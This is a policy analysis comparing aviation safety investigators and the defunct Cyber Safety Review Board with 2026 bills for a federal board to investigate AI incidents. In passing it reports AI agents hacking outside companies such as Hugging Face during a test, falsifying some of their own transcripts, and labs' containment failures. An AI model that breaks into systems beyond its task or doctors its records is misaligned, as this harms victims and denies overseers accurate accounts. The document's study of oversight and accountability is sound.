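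The president appoints the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them (NTSB, 2026). Members serve five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have a professional background in a field such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction. Under the statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

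### How an investigation runs

The aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls. It must also preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes charge of them. A "go team" of specialists, on call around the clock, then travels to the site, where each leads a group working on one subject, such as engines, weather or air traffic control.

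NTSB investigators can enter the site, copy records, take parts away for testing, and subpoena documents and witnesses, and federal courts can enforce the subpoenas. The NTSB's inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that somebody may have caused the accident by an intentional crime. After some aviation accidents, the board can set up a special board of inquiry that includes outsiders. The statute, as reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, requires these outsiders to have relevant training and experience and no financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident, and it gives them the same authority as the NTSB.

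No agency could employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so the NTSB borrows them from the companies under investigation. Under this "party system", the board picks organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and that can supply useful technical staff. The parties are typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA has a right to take part, but lawyers and insurers are excluded. The parties' engineers help to examine the wreckage and interpret the data under an NTSB group leader. They can submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the report.

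Parties also agree not to discuss the investigation publicly without permission, and the NTSB punishes those that break this agreement. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had released information that investigators had not yet verified. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX 9, after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters. In the Hugging Face inquiry, by contrast, the company under investigation set the scope and could redact the investigators' report.

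The weakness of the party system is that it gives an early look at the evidence to parties who are likely to be defendants later. RAND, a research organisation, warned of this conflict of interest in a review for the NTSB at the end of the 1990s and urged the board to use more outside experts. The parties' opposing interests keep them honest to a degree, since a manufacturer that tries to blame the pilots has to do it in front of the pilots' union.

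The NTSB publishes most of what it collects. Factual reports, interview transcripts and test results go into a public file called the docket. After major accidents the board may question witnesses at a public hearing, as it did for two days in May 2026 over the crash of UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane, in Kentucky. At the end of an investigation, the members also settle the findings in public. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, explained in her *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* (2026) that members and staff were meeting for the first time to discuss the draft report. The law on open meetings requires that discussion to be public.

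The NTSB may publish a transcript of a cockpit voice recording but never the audio. AI has recently undermined this compromise. The board had posted spectrograms, which are images of sound, in a docket. LatestLY reports that outsiders combined these with the published transcript to synthesise approximations of dead pilots' voices, and that the NTSB responded by suspending public access to crash records. A body investigating AI incidents would have the same problem if it published transcripts with users' data or details of an exploit removed, because someone might reconstruct the missing material.

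### Causes without blame

The NTSB conducts no-fault investigations, which explain causes and recommend changes without assigning legal blame. International rules for air accident investigation follow the same principle and make prevention the sole objective. The practical reason is that a mechanic who expects a lawsuit will call a lawyer, but may tell investigators what happened if the only purpose is to help explain the crash.

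US law backs this up by barring the use of any part of the board's report, including its conclusion on the probable cause, in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The rule does not cover the facts investigators gathered. Victims' families can use the measurements and interview records and can question investigators about what they saw, but they need their own experts to prove the cause. This division is sensible, but it only partly protects companies, and the facts alone may be damaging enough to make their staff cautious.

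The principle also binds only the investigator. PBS reported that in March 2026 a fire engine collided with an Air Canada jet on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing both pilots, and that the NTSB was investigating. By August the FAA was moving to fire two air traffic controllers. According to *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026), this opened a wider debate about staffing and a practice controllers call the "early shove". Whatever the merits of the firings, other controllers now have a reason to say less about that practice.

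A no-fault investigation can still criticise managers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigations of the Hugging Face break-in risk giving OpenAI a defence if they concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the design of its environment and management's decisions. This is a good objection to a narrow inquiry, but the NTSB routinely examines training, supervision and company decisions, and it can name an organisation's failure as a cause without determining liability.

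### From a collision to a changed rule

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Besides examining the wreckage and flight recorders, investigators checked how often aircraft had come close to colliding there before. They counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. One helicopter route ran beneath a runway approach, with a vertical gap of only about 75 feet in places.

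About six weeks after the crash, the board called the design of this airspace an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations. According to the NTSB, the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the route to helicopters. The full inquiry took far longer. The board held a three-day, 33-hour hearing in the summer of 2025 and met to adopt its final report in January 2026. The NTSB (2026) told Congress that the report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

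Much of the criticism was directed at the FAA. Fields, Funk and White (2026) reported in *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* that board members were deeply troubled by years of ignored warnings about helicopter traffic. Officials who answered to the Secretary of Transportation would have found it harder to criticize the agency in public.

The FAA, the Army and the airlines can all reject the NTSB's recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any refusal, but other recipients have no such duty. Still, by the NTSB's own long-running count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. That is a high rate for a body that can't compel adoption, but it includes alternative measures that the board accepted and doesn't reflect long delays. For example,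 the NTSB had recommended cockpit equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft for well over a decade before the Potomac collision.

Congress can require agencies to act on the NTSB's recommendations. In March 2026 the NTSB backed the revised text of a House bill, the ALERT Act, which would require the FAA and the transportation and defence departments to act on the Potomac report. PBS reported that most of the victims' families wanted stricter requirements. The board gets much of its influence from public attention after a disaster, and an AI incident that kills nobody might not attract enough attention.

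### Confessing to NASA

ASRS also grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

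The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975 and promised limited immunity to people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened, with a strip for their name and contact details. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the strip, date-stamped, as proof of filing. NASA removes names, employers and exact dates before adding reports to a public database. It also alerts the FAA, or whoever else can fix the problem, to urgent hazards and shares lessons in a monthly newsletter.

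FAA rules bar the agency from using an ASRS report against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes, and cases that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent get no protection. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

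These terms attract roughly 100,000 reports a year. Reporting is voluntary, so nobody can calculate from this total how often a given mistake happens. METR's list of 44 AI incidents has the same limitation. Collecting reports of near misses also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Data showing thousands of close encounters near Reagan National existed before the collision, just as OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

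| Question | NTSB | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | An independent federal agency with five members | NASA |
| Who pays? | Congress, through the annual budget | The FAA |
| What triggers it? | An accident or a listed serious incident | Anyone who chooses to report a mistake or hazard |
| What can it compel? | Physical evidence, documents and testimony | Nothing |
| Who sees the evidence? | Investigators and parties, then mostly the public | NASA's analysts; others see it without names |
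| What is published? | The facts, the findings and the probable cause | A selection of anonymised reports, and safety alerts |
| Who checks it? | Congress, and the president through appointments; courts decline to review its findings on cause | NASA and the FAA |
| What follows? | Recommendations that recipients may refuse | Warnings that recipients may ignore |

### Arnold and Llerena's proposal

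In September 2026, shortly after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena proposed in The Guardian that Congress create an AI investigator modelled on the NTSB. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. According to Common Dreams, they argued that although several attorneys general had shown interest in the attack, no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts and examine OpenAI's conduct.

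The federal body that Arnold and Llerena propose could compel documents and testimony. It would have staff capable of examining the AI systems involved and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only on clear triggers, and each investigation would be confined to the incident. A statute would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over the others so that companies did not face duplicate inquiries.

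The single agency would solve the problem of overlapping inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues list at least seven into the Hugging Face incident, by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Most concern possible legal violations, which gives OpenAI's staff good reason to talk through lawyers. However, the NTSB has priority only over other federal agencies, so an agency with the same powers would not have priority over the states.

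An investigation confined to a single incident can miss relevant earlier events. An investigator limited to the July attack might have had to ignore the earlier message boards, as METR's team did. The NTSB started with one collision over the Potomac and ended up examining more than three years of close encounters. An AI investigator would need the same freedom to decide where an incident begins.

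The idea predates the Hugging Face attack. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already suggested, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, that an investigative safety board could support better safety policy. A guide for US states, covered by StateScoop, presents incident investigation as the next phase of AI governance and also uses the NTSB as an example. In 2026 there were more incidents to investigate. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all hacked outsiders, and bills in Congress have since taken up the idea of a board. At an event in August, Arnold also called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into the models that companies use internally (LawAI, 2026). An investigator would need both because a company may be the only one to know that its agents broke into something, whereas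 a plane crash is hard to miss.

### Where AI differs from aviation

Aircraft carry flight recorders because regulators require them, and the recorders can survive most crashes. After a crash, the NTSB reads them in its own laboratory. AI developers decide for themselves what to record and how long to keep it, and they control the servers that hold the records. In the 737 MAX 9 case, Boeing could not produce documents showing who had removed and refitted the door plug, and its security video had already been overwritten. Even with strong legal powers, such as subpoenas, an investigator of AI incidents would face the same problem unless a regulator had already required developers to keep transcripts, model versions and training records in a form that agents could not alter. The last condition is important because METR found that agents had falsified some of their own transcripts.

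The party system might adapt quite well to AI incidents. OpenAI's engineers would have to take part, because nobody else understands its training system, but they would work under a government investigator. Hugging Face would also be a party, with its own server logs and a strong incentive to contradict a self-serving account from OpenAI. ExploitGym's creators could respond if OpenAI blamed their test, which the agents were taking. The system would work much less well for an incident confined to one developer's own computers, because that developer would be the manufacturer, the operator and the owner of the site where the incident happened.

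The NTSB's priority over the police would be harder to copy. The NTSB gives up that priority when somebody may have caused an accident on purpose, which is rare in aviation. But nearly every AI break-in looks like a deliberate crime at first, as the one at Hugging Face did. An investigator of AI incidents would often have to begin alongside a criminal inquiry and take the lead only once it was clear that no human attacker was involved.

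Trade secrets complicate investigations in both aviation and AI, but more so in AI. The law lets the NTSB publish a company's trade secret if safety requires it, even if the company objects, after giving the company notice and usually a chance to comment. Aircraft makers also have to show the FAA their designs before they can sell anything, and rivals can inspect the finished product. AI developers have no comparable habit of disclosure, and a full account of why a model misbehaved could also reveal how to train a model. An AI board could keep the NTSB's procedure, but it would probably have to describe causes more vaguely and share the details only with a small group of officials and evaluators.

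The number of incidents looks manageable if the investigator can choose its cases. The NTSB handles more than 1,000 domestic investigations at a time and helps with over 200 foreign ones. Most concern small aircraft and need only a short inquiry. Outside aviation, the board has more discretion and, according to PolicyRisk, selects cases by severity, significance for safety and potential for wider improvements. An AI board would need similar discretion from the start, because so many agents are running that people could report thousands of minor oversteps a week.

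Speed is a more serious problem. The Potomac inquiry took a year, which is quick by the NTSB's standards, and helicopters and airliners changed very little in that time. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then it had deactivated the model responsible for most of it. A report published a year later would explain the behaviour of a model that nobody used. Investigators could instead publish what is already clear within weeks, as with the urgent recommendations of March 2025, and keep investigating the rest. The slower work would still be worthwhile if the cause lay in a training method that developers continued to use.

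Finally, airlines gain from one another's safety. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, and many airlines operate the same aircraft, so a defect that one discovers also endangers the others. AI companies have less reason to help one another. Customers worried about one developer's agents can switch to a rival's, and a method that makes agents more reliable is a selling point. But AI companies do have some interests in common. LawAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, which suggests that they shared weaknesses, and a disaster at one company could bring strict regulation for all of them. These common interests may not be enough to make companies share information, so an AI board would need to use its power to compel them more often than the NTSB does.

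Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a government-run confidential reporting system for AI in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) and named ASRS among its models. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the system's staff. Pilots report to NASA partly to protect their licences, but AI researchers have no licences to lose and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer. The safe harbour would therefore have to protect them from the company as well as from the government. Removing names would also achieve less, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone reading about agents that built a message board on a package server would guess which company it was, so published reports would have to be much less specific than NASA's. Some demand for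 such a channel does exist, since companies shared two incidents with METR anonymously.

### Who can fire the investigators

The NTSB's independence has been under strain since 2025. The White House removed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chair, in May 2025. In March 2026 it fired Todd Inman, a Republican, who had been the lead board member on scene after the Potomac collision. According to *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct* (Funk, 2026), the White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the firing "a political hit job". Funk adds that such dismissals at independent agencies were extremely unusual before 2025.

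Michael Graham, who had replaced Brown as vice chairman, then announced that he would retire on 2 October, months after the Senate had confirmed him for another five years. The announcement gave no reason for the timing. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reports that his departure would leave three members unless the Senate seated a replacement in time. The board needs at least three members to do its work. Graham and Inman were the two members Homendy introduced at the Potomac meeting in January.

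Courts have meanwhile weakened the legal barrier to such removals. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, and its ruling lets the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The NTSB is arguably different because it regulates nobody. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but WEAA (2026) reports that his examples were bodies such as the Tax Court and the Federal Reserve's board. By early November a federal judge had upheld Brown's firing and rejected his claim of racial discrimination, according to Moore's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026).

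The NTSB is also under financial pressure. According to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze cut its staff from a high of 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, and the agency expected more people to leave. Investigators of the UPS crash worked for weeks without pay during a government shutdown, the NTSB (2026) said at the end of its hearing in May.

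None of this proves that anyone has changed an NTSB finding for political reasons. The board severely criticised the FAA in January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal. But even if Congress copied the NTSB's statute word for word for an AI board, the president could dismiss its members during an investigation. The board's independence would then have to depend more on career staff who control the evidence, a public docket, and a legal deadline for publishing the facts even if the board has too few members to agree on a cause.

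## The US Cyber Safety Review Board and the 2026 bills for a new board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024. It had almost none of the NTSB's legal protections, and in January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed all its members. In autumn 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills to create a successor that would also investigate AI incidents.

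### A board created by executive order

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021. Five months earlier, investigators had discovered that Russian spies had entered several federal agencies through a SolarWinds software update. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and Senator Mark Warner had been calling for such a panel. An executive order was quicker than a statute, but it allowed a later president to abolish the board without asking Congress.

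The board's first 15 members began serving in February 2022. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, was the deputy chair. The other officials came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the members from outside government included employees of Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. All the members kept their usual jobs, which gave the government access to people who knew how large companies defend themselves and whom it would have struggled to hire. It also meant that some members worked for companies the board might have to investigate, or for those companies' competitors.

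The board had no subpoena power and relied on what it called "voluntary cooperation", according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). It also couldn't choose its own cases and had to wait for an assignment from the president, the secretary of homeland security or the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is DHS's cyber defence agency.

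| Question | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | DHS, through a part-time board of officials and outside experts |
| Who pays? | DHS |
| What triggers it? | An assignment from the president, the secretary or CISA's director |
| What can it compel? | Nothing |
| Who sees the evidence? | The board's staff, and members without a conflict of interest |
| What is published? | A report with findings and recommendations |
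| Who checks it? | The secretary, who can dismiss the members |
| What follows? | Recommendations that recipients may refuse |

DHS knew the arrangement was fragile. In April 2023 it sent Congress its draft of *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have established the board in statute but kept it inside the department. The Biden administration also wanted the board to have limited subpoena power. Congress did not pass the bill.

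Herr (2024), a researcher at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that nobody should mistake the Cyber Safety Review Board for a finished product. He pointed out that the first US body for investigating civil aviation accidents dated from the 1920s, and that the NTSB took its current form only in the 1970s, after some significant battles over membership, size and independence. The comparison was fair, but the board had less than three years to develop.

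### Log4j, Lapsus$ and Microsoft

The board's first review was about a flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to record events. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take control of a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The board reported in July 2022 that unrepaired copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. It also said, to some people's surprise, that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. One federal department still spent 33,000 staff hours on the clean-up. Volunteers maintained Log4j and had little reason to hide anything, so the review did little to test voluntary cooperation.

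The second review, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The group had broken into companies such as Nvidia, Okta and Uber without especially advanced methods. Its members bought stolen passwords, bribed employees, and tricked phone companies into moving victims' numbers to SIM cards the hackers controlled, which let them receive login codes sent by text message. The board recommended that companies stop relying on such codes and that regulators make phone companies harder to fool. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules on SIM cards that November, but it had proposed them two years earlier, so the board deserves only part of the credit.

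The board's third and best-known review covered an intrusion in May and June 2023, when hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the forged tokens open business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, with the help of detailed logs for which it paid extra.

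In its April 2024 report, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It judged the company's security culture inadequate and said that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a computer crashed. Microsoft later found that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but it didn't correct its public account until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

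Microsoft's response was substantial, although nobody could have forced it to act. In May 2024 it promised to put security ahead of new features whenever the two conflicted, and to tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

The board had no legal powers, yet it got Microsoft to withdraw a wrong explanation and change how it pays its executives. This suggests that a board can get results without subpoenas. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because it sells a great deal of software to the federal government and the victims included a cabinet secretary. An AI developer with fewer government contracts, or one whose agents had hacked a small foreign company, would be under less pressure. The board also had an advantage over METR's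 team at OpenAI because Microsoft did not write the board's list of questions.

### Conflicts of interest and missing cases

Biden's order had named the SolarWinds campaign as the subject of the board's first review, but the board never carried it out. DHS assigned the board Log4j instead, arguing that the government and private firms had already studied SolarWinds closely. Critics found this unconvincing, partly because the Russian hackers had also exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and an early review might have drawn attention to the company's security before the Chinese intrusion of 2023. Federal agencies had their own failures to explain in the SolarWinds case, and the officials who could assign the board its cases belonged to the same government. DHS may have had good reasons for choosing Log4j, but outsiders had no way to check.

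The conflicts of interest were more obvious. Hanson reports that in 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS to review the board's structure before bringing it back, because "there is currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest." That was somewhat overstated, since members did step aside from cases. Adkins took no part in the Microsoft review because Google competes with Microsoft, and another member served as acting deputy chair. Still, the public had to trust the board to decide who should step aside, and each recusal left it with one fewer expert.

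For AI the problem would be worse, because thousands of companies employ good network defenders but only a handful train frontier models. If an AI board included one employee each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, an incident at any of the four would involve one member's employer and the other three members' rival. The mixed model still appeals to some legislators. A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of becoming law, made up of officials, independent experts and experts with ties to AI developers. The commerce secretary and the heads of the national standards institute and CISA, among others, would choose the members. Mixed membership may be tolerable for a board that gives general advice on risks, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular developer had been careless.

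Part-time membership also limits how deep a review can go. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) notes that investigations of plane crashes and oil spills can take years, and argues that the board needed the right tools and structure to develop. Members with demanding jobs at Google or the FBI can question witnesses and debate a draft, but they don't have months to read 1,300 transcripts, let alone retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changes.

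### The dismissals of January 2025

When President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the board was in the middle of its fourth review, which concerned Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had penetrated the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies. That day, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo dismissing all members of the department's advisory committees. According to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, the memo cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources" and the need to concentrate on national security. Gizmodo reported that DHS told the dismissed members they were welcome to reapply. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA whom Trump had fired in his first term, had resigned from the board two days earlier.

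The memo covered every advisory committee, so it doesn't prove that anyone wanted to stop this particular review. But Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had served on or worked with two other DHS committees, considered the mass dismissal purely political. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), he wrote that it broke with how such committees had worked in the past and was guaranteed to produce members who would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

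DHS left the board empty, which was arguably worse than filling it with loyalists, the outcome Bellovin had feared. In May 2025 four Democratic senators (Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin) asked then homeland security secretary Kristi Noem to re-establish the board, calling it vital to national security, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported. They wrote that the dismissals had "effectively terminated" the Salt Typhoon review. By late November 2026 DHS had still not announced any new members, according to Hanson.

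The vacancy became conspicuous that month, when Microsoft's email service, the air traffic control network, online banking at several large banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency all failed within six days. Officials and companies said none of the failures was an attack. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account covering them all. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that crashes lead to investigations and new standards, but "Software has no standing equivalent." The old board might not have reviewed these failures either, since all three of its completed reviews dealt with security flaws or attackers.

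### Senator Markey's bill

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. He argued that the public was learning critical details of AI-enabled attacks "piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their failures. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the main provisions.

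The bill follows the NTSB's design closely. The president would appoint five members to five-year terms, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce but would not be part of an agency that defends networks or regulates companies.

The board's core task would be to conduct "independent and impartial reviews and assessments" of hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It could also examine systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal oversight, and near misses, which the bill describes as unauthorised hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted". Including federal oversight is a good idea. The NTSB's harshest findings about the Potomac collision concerned the FAA, and an AI board may well find that an agency received a warning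 and did not act on it.

The board could subpoena witnesses, which would have made a difference in the Hugging Face case, where METR's team could not ask who had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. But a subpoena mostly produces testimony and existing records. To find out why a model behaved as it did, investigators would have to run it, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of the attack. Aviation law addresses the equivalent problem by letting the NTSB take parts away for testing. An AI board would need an equally explicit right to have a model restored and to experiment on it, in a place secure enough that nobody could steal it.

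Johnson lists engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts among the board's staff. These specialists are well suited to reconstructing a break-in, and full-time staff would correct one of the old board's main weaknesses. But they may lack the expertise to examine how training rewarded a model for persistence or taught it to cooperate with other agents, unless "engineers" includes researchers who have trained large models. Without such researchers, the board would be best at the part of the job that Hugging Face's own security team could already do. The board would probably have to borrow them from METR or universities.

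Finally, under the bill, the board would work independently of regulation and enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability. This should make witnesses more willing to talk, as it does in aviation. But a state attorney general could still sue over the same facts, and a company's lawyers would care more about whether the board's evidence could be used in that suit than about whether the board lays blame. The NTSB's rule on the use of its reports in damages suits would be a reasonable model here too.

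### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 17 November 2026, less than a week after the first of the outages. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to the bill's official title, the board would "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents." *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers the bill alongside proposals for safeguards on the federal government's own AI agents and for closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

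A focus on root causes suits AI incidents because an agent that breaks into a company during a test may have no human attacker behind it, and an investigation that starts by looking for one will waste time. Silvers, the old board's chair, supports the bill because it would "mandate these reviews by law". If the duty is firm enough, officials could no longer skip an embarrassing case the way they skipped SolarWinds.

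The bill seems to give its board weaker powers than Markey's, since Hanson mentions a subpoena power only in Markey's. Housing the board in CISA also repeats the mistake that Congress corrected for the NTSB in 1974. CISA helps federal agencies defend their networks and warns companies about threats, so a thorough investigation will sometimes have to examine whether CISA did its job. Its director is a political appointee who answers to the secretary of homeland security. In November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio for the post. LoSapio is the head of security at Palantir, a large supplier of AI software to the government. He would presumably step aside from any case that involved Palantir, but the conflicts of interest that troubled the old board would then extend to the head of the agency.

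One argument for putting the board in CISA is that the agency already has secure facilities, relationships with companies, and staff who know how to handle stolen credentials and unpublished flaws. A new independent agency might spend its first two years finding an office and hiring people, and several more AI incidents would probably occur in the meantime. Members of Congress who dislike new agencies may also find it easier to support a board inside an existing one.

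| Fault of the old board | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rested on an executive order | Repaired by statute | Repaired by statute |
| Sat inside DHS | Repaired | Kept |
| Could not compel evidence | Repaired for testimony; access to models uncertain | Apparently kept |
| Officials chose the cases | Probably repaired, as the board would be independent | Partly repaired if reviews are mandatory |
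| Members worked for technology companies | Repaired if members must give up other jobs | Depends on who may serve |
| Part-time members without their own investigators | Repaired for computer forensics | Depends on CISA's resources |
| An official could dismiss everyone | Harder, but perhaps still possible | Probably kept |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Silvers told Hanson that many people in cybersecurity hope the next Congress will take up the subject. Zabierek added that Congress should fund a review board as well as authorise it.

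There is some support in both parties. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety, launched on 19 November, are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers that number notable given that the White House opposes regulating AI. The caucus wants to respond to AI security incidents by bringing developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers. These briefings would be useful, but they can't replace an investigation, because the developer decides what to say.

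At a hearing in early December, Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies and signalled that they would investigate the companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A board that finds causes and issues no rules could in principle satisfy both parties, because it would also reveal which existing laws had not been enforced. A bill to create one will be harder to pass if Republicans see the board as a first step towards regulation.

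### Appointment and removal

A president who dislikes an investigative board can choose friendly members, fire unfriendly ones, or leave seats vacant. Markey's bill offers decent protection against choosing friendly members. If the five terms were staggered so that one ended each year, a president would fill four seats in a single term, but the Senate would have to approve each choice and the president's party could hold no more than three seats. Under the old system, the secretary of homeland security could choose every member.

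The bill protects board members much less against being fired. Fixed terms used to imply that a president needed a good reason to remove a member early, but Trump v. Slaughter weakened that protection. The ruling might not apply to Markey's board because, like the NTSB, it would not regulate anyone. But a federal judge upheld the dismissal of the NTSB's vice chair.

A limit on party membership also does not stop a president from leaving the other party's seats empty. The nearest precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes. It is quite similar to the board Markey proposes, since it has five Senate-confirmed seats, allows no more than three members from one party, and has no power to punish anyone. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for a quorum.

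Senate confirmation can prolong vacancies. DHS could have appointed a new Cyber Safety Review Board in an afternoon, whereas replacing Senate-confirmed members can take many months even when everyone acts in good faith. Under a hostile president, the seats might stay empty for years. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a similar weakness, because it would require CISA to have a board without ensuring that anyone is appointed to it.

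Congress could still reduce the damage from a dismissal. When DHS dismissed the old board, its members had published nothing on Salt Typhoon, so the public lost whatever they had learned. A statute could require the staff to publish an interim account of the facts whenever a board loses its quorum, and to pass the evidence to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A president could then end an investigation but would find it harder to suppress the findings. After Slaughter, these provisions would protect a board's independence more than another clause about the grounds for dismissal, which the courts might not enforce.

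### Three incidents and the Markey board's remit

Markey introduced the bill in response to hacks by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, but his proposed board may not have clear authority over the best known of these hacks.

The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest to classify. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes the agents' target as the data pipelines of a fellow AI company. These were not federal information systems, which US law defines as systems that an agency uses or operates, or that someone else operates on its behalf. Whether they were critical infrastructure is debatable. The government lists information technology among its 16 critical sectors, but the usual legal definition covers only systems so vital to the United States that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public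 health and safety. Losing Hugging Face would disrupt many AI developers, but probably not enough to meet that definition.

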